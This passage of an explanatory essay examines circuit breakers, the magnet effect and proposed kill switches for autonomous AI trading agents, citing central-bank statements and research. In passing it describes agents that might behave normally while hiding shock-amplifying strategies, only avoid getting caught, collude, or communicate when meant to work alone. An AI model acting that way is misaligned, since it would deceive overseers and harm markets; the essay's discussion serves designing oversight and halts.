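Chen and colleagues found support for the model's predictions in market data. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) instead examined a small group of shares that rose to their daily price ceiling while the rest of the market collapsed. On one measure, it found that the pull of the ceiling increased sixfold when the index came within 3 per cent of the market-wide threshold. The exact figure is unreliable because the sample was small and the result depends on which measure is used.

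There is also evidence against the effect. David Abad and Roberto Pascual studied the Spanish stock exchange, where a share that reaches its price limit goes into a short auction, and reported in 2007 that traders did not rush to trade before the limit. This may be compatible with the Chinese experience, because a trader has much less to fear from an auction of a few minutes than from a market that closes until the next day. Traders rushing to beat a nearby threshold also cannot have contributed much to the halt of 16 March 2020, because it began within about a second of the opening.

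Designers can also change what triggers the halt. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann's *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (2019) showed that triggering a halt at a set level of volatility, instead of a set price, reduces the side effects. The freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulated market had this general kind of trigger, but their agents had no information about the freeze and could not learn to anticipate it.

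### Why the cause is hard to establish

Markets nearly always approach a circuit breaker's threshold because of volatility and heavy selling, which a magnet effect would also produce. To tell whether the breaker added to them, a researcher needs to know what would have happened on the same day without it.

On 7 January 2016, with a circuit breaker in force, Shanghai's main index fell 7 per cent in minutes. Investors also sold heavily when no breaker was in force, and the index fell 5.3 per cent on 11 January and 6.4 per cent on 26 January, but those falls took full trading days. The comparison is rough, because in the first week of January the currency was also weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The breaker probably made that week's falls faster, but nobody can say how much smaller they would have been without it.

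Many observations from the same days are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations of trading in individual Chinese companies. These all came from around just four halts on two days, and whatever else frightened investors on those days affected thousands of companies at once. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied nine halts in six countries, but all took place in March 2020, during the same pandemic.

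Pauses in single shares are much more common. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, collected 3,271 of them from two European trading venues. With a sample that size, researchers can separate the effect of a threshold from the effect of a particular day's news, but only for short pauses in one share, when investors can still trade everything else.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling the same hypothetical market with and without a circuit breaker. This isolates the breaker's effect, but the model has to assume how investors behave. Even a perfect study of past halts would describe markets in which people and conventional algorithms did most of the trading. An agent trained on profit could learn where the threshold is and sell ahead of it more consistently than people do, and past halts can't show how strong the magnet effect would then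 be.

### The Bank of England and a switch for the whole market

The Bank of England has discussed this possibility more openly than most regulators. In his 2024 speech, Hall warned that an agent that had learned to profit from amplifying shocks could still behave normally on ordinary days. He therefore wanted firms to test agents in hostile scenarios and to keep testing them after launch, because agents can change one another's behaviour.

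Hall also wanted firms to train agents on the regulators' rule book. He was cautiously optimistic about this but said tests would have to show that an agent valued following the rules and was not merely avoiding getting caught. The later experiments on reward-seeking make that requirement look harder to meet than it did in 2024.

In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, he said the job was to monitor whether adoption was developing as expected, and that the Bank would normally raise any concerns with the firms first. In January 2026 the committee criticised what it called a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected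 that description and, in a letter reported in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, including work on herding.

By June the Bank's position had moved. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a human approve everything they do is "unlikely to be realistic". She asked whether markets need a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether an agent's objective could include public policy aims, so she was considering both faster correction and a better objective. Seers, who reported the speech for Reuters, called it a potential shift after the Bank had insisted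 for years that existing frameworks were enough.

TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, took a similar view that month. The board thought people could not practically monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows, because one agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal. It wanted firms to list the actions that are forbidden and those that need a person's approval.

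A market-wide kill switch could stop all trading or only the AI agents. Stopping all trading would be an ordinary circuit breaker with a new trigger, and investors might rush to sell before it took effect. Stopping only the agents would be more precise, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from them. A large firm can label its algorithms, but a language model's orders through an ordinary customer's account may look like the customer's own. If agents come to supply much of the market's liquidity, switching them off during a crash would also leave the remaining sellers with even fewer buyers.

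Calls for a kill switch have continued despite these difficulties. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted one without waiting for new regulation. On 12 November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a new warning from Hall that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity supply.

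Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. It linked this difficulty mainly to cyber attacks and operational failures. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also thought agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments faster and leave less time to respond, even if each agent pursued its objective as intended.

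The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, supports this:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
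| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers financial firms generally, and an agent with broad autonomy might be answering customers instead of trading. So Hall's November 2026 warning doesn't contradict his October 2025 statement. The Bank has not reported a market crash caused by AI agents, but in the intervening year agents became more capable and their behaviour elsewhere changed.

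As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have adopted a market-wide kill switch for AI agents. The Financial Stability Board has set out 12 practices for responsible adoption, which cover management oversight, testing and incidents, but it cannot make firms follow them. The Bank is running Project Logos with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, using simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios. The results may help show which agent designs lead to herding and whether a halt would contain it.

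### What a halt needs

Automatic halts suit share markets unusually well. A share price is a single number that reflects thousands of decisions within milliseconds, so a program can compare it with a threshold. All US exchanges apply the same market-wide halt, so sellers cannot move to another exchange. Exchanges can also cancel many trades afterwards, as they did with the most extreme ones in 2010.

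| Setting | A live measure of harm | One place to stop it | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | Price | Yes, through common rules | Partly |
| Crypto futures | Price | No, each exchange acts alone | Rarely |
| A feed ranked by engagement | None | Yes, the company | The ranking, but not its effect on readers |
| A coding agent with access to a database | None | Usually, if someone is watching | If the host keeps copies |
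| Agents from many companies on the open internet | None | No | Depends on the action |

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that circuit breakers for groups of interacting agents respond to signals other than price, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over a shared resource, or the rapid creation of new tools. A breaker would first raise costs or limit request rates for particular agents, and pause wider activity only if necessary. Because these signals measure activity rather than harm, they would produce false alarms whenever agents were busy for good reasons. They might still have helped with OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because those agents were supposed to be working alone and almost any traffic between them was a warning sign.

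Finding a place to apply the halt may be harder. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies at least six points at which someone could interrupt an AI agent, from the model and the program around it to the servers, the computing hardware and the power supply. Different firms often run the model and the program, and a halt at any one point leaves the rest of the system running. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that a company running a whole group of agents can stop them itself, and that companies sharing a platform can agree on rules. The open internet has no central authority, so nobody can halt agents there the way an exchange halts trading. Wang and Saxena list as an open problem how to revoke an agent's authority across every service it uses within the time a market cascade takes.

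Stopping must also be safer than carrying on. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a hospital or an electricity grid may need its systems to keep working. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore limits even its most drastic pause to non-essential activity. An agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing.
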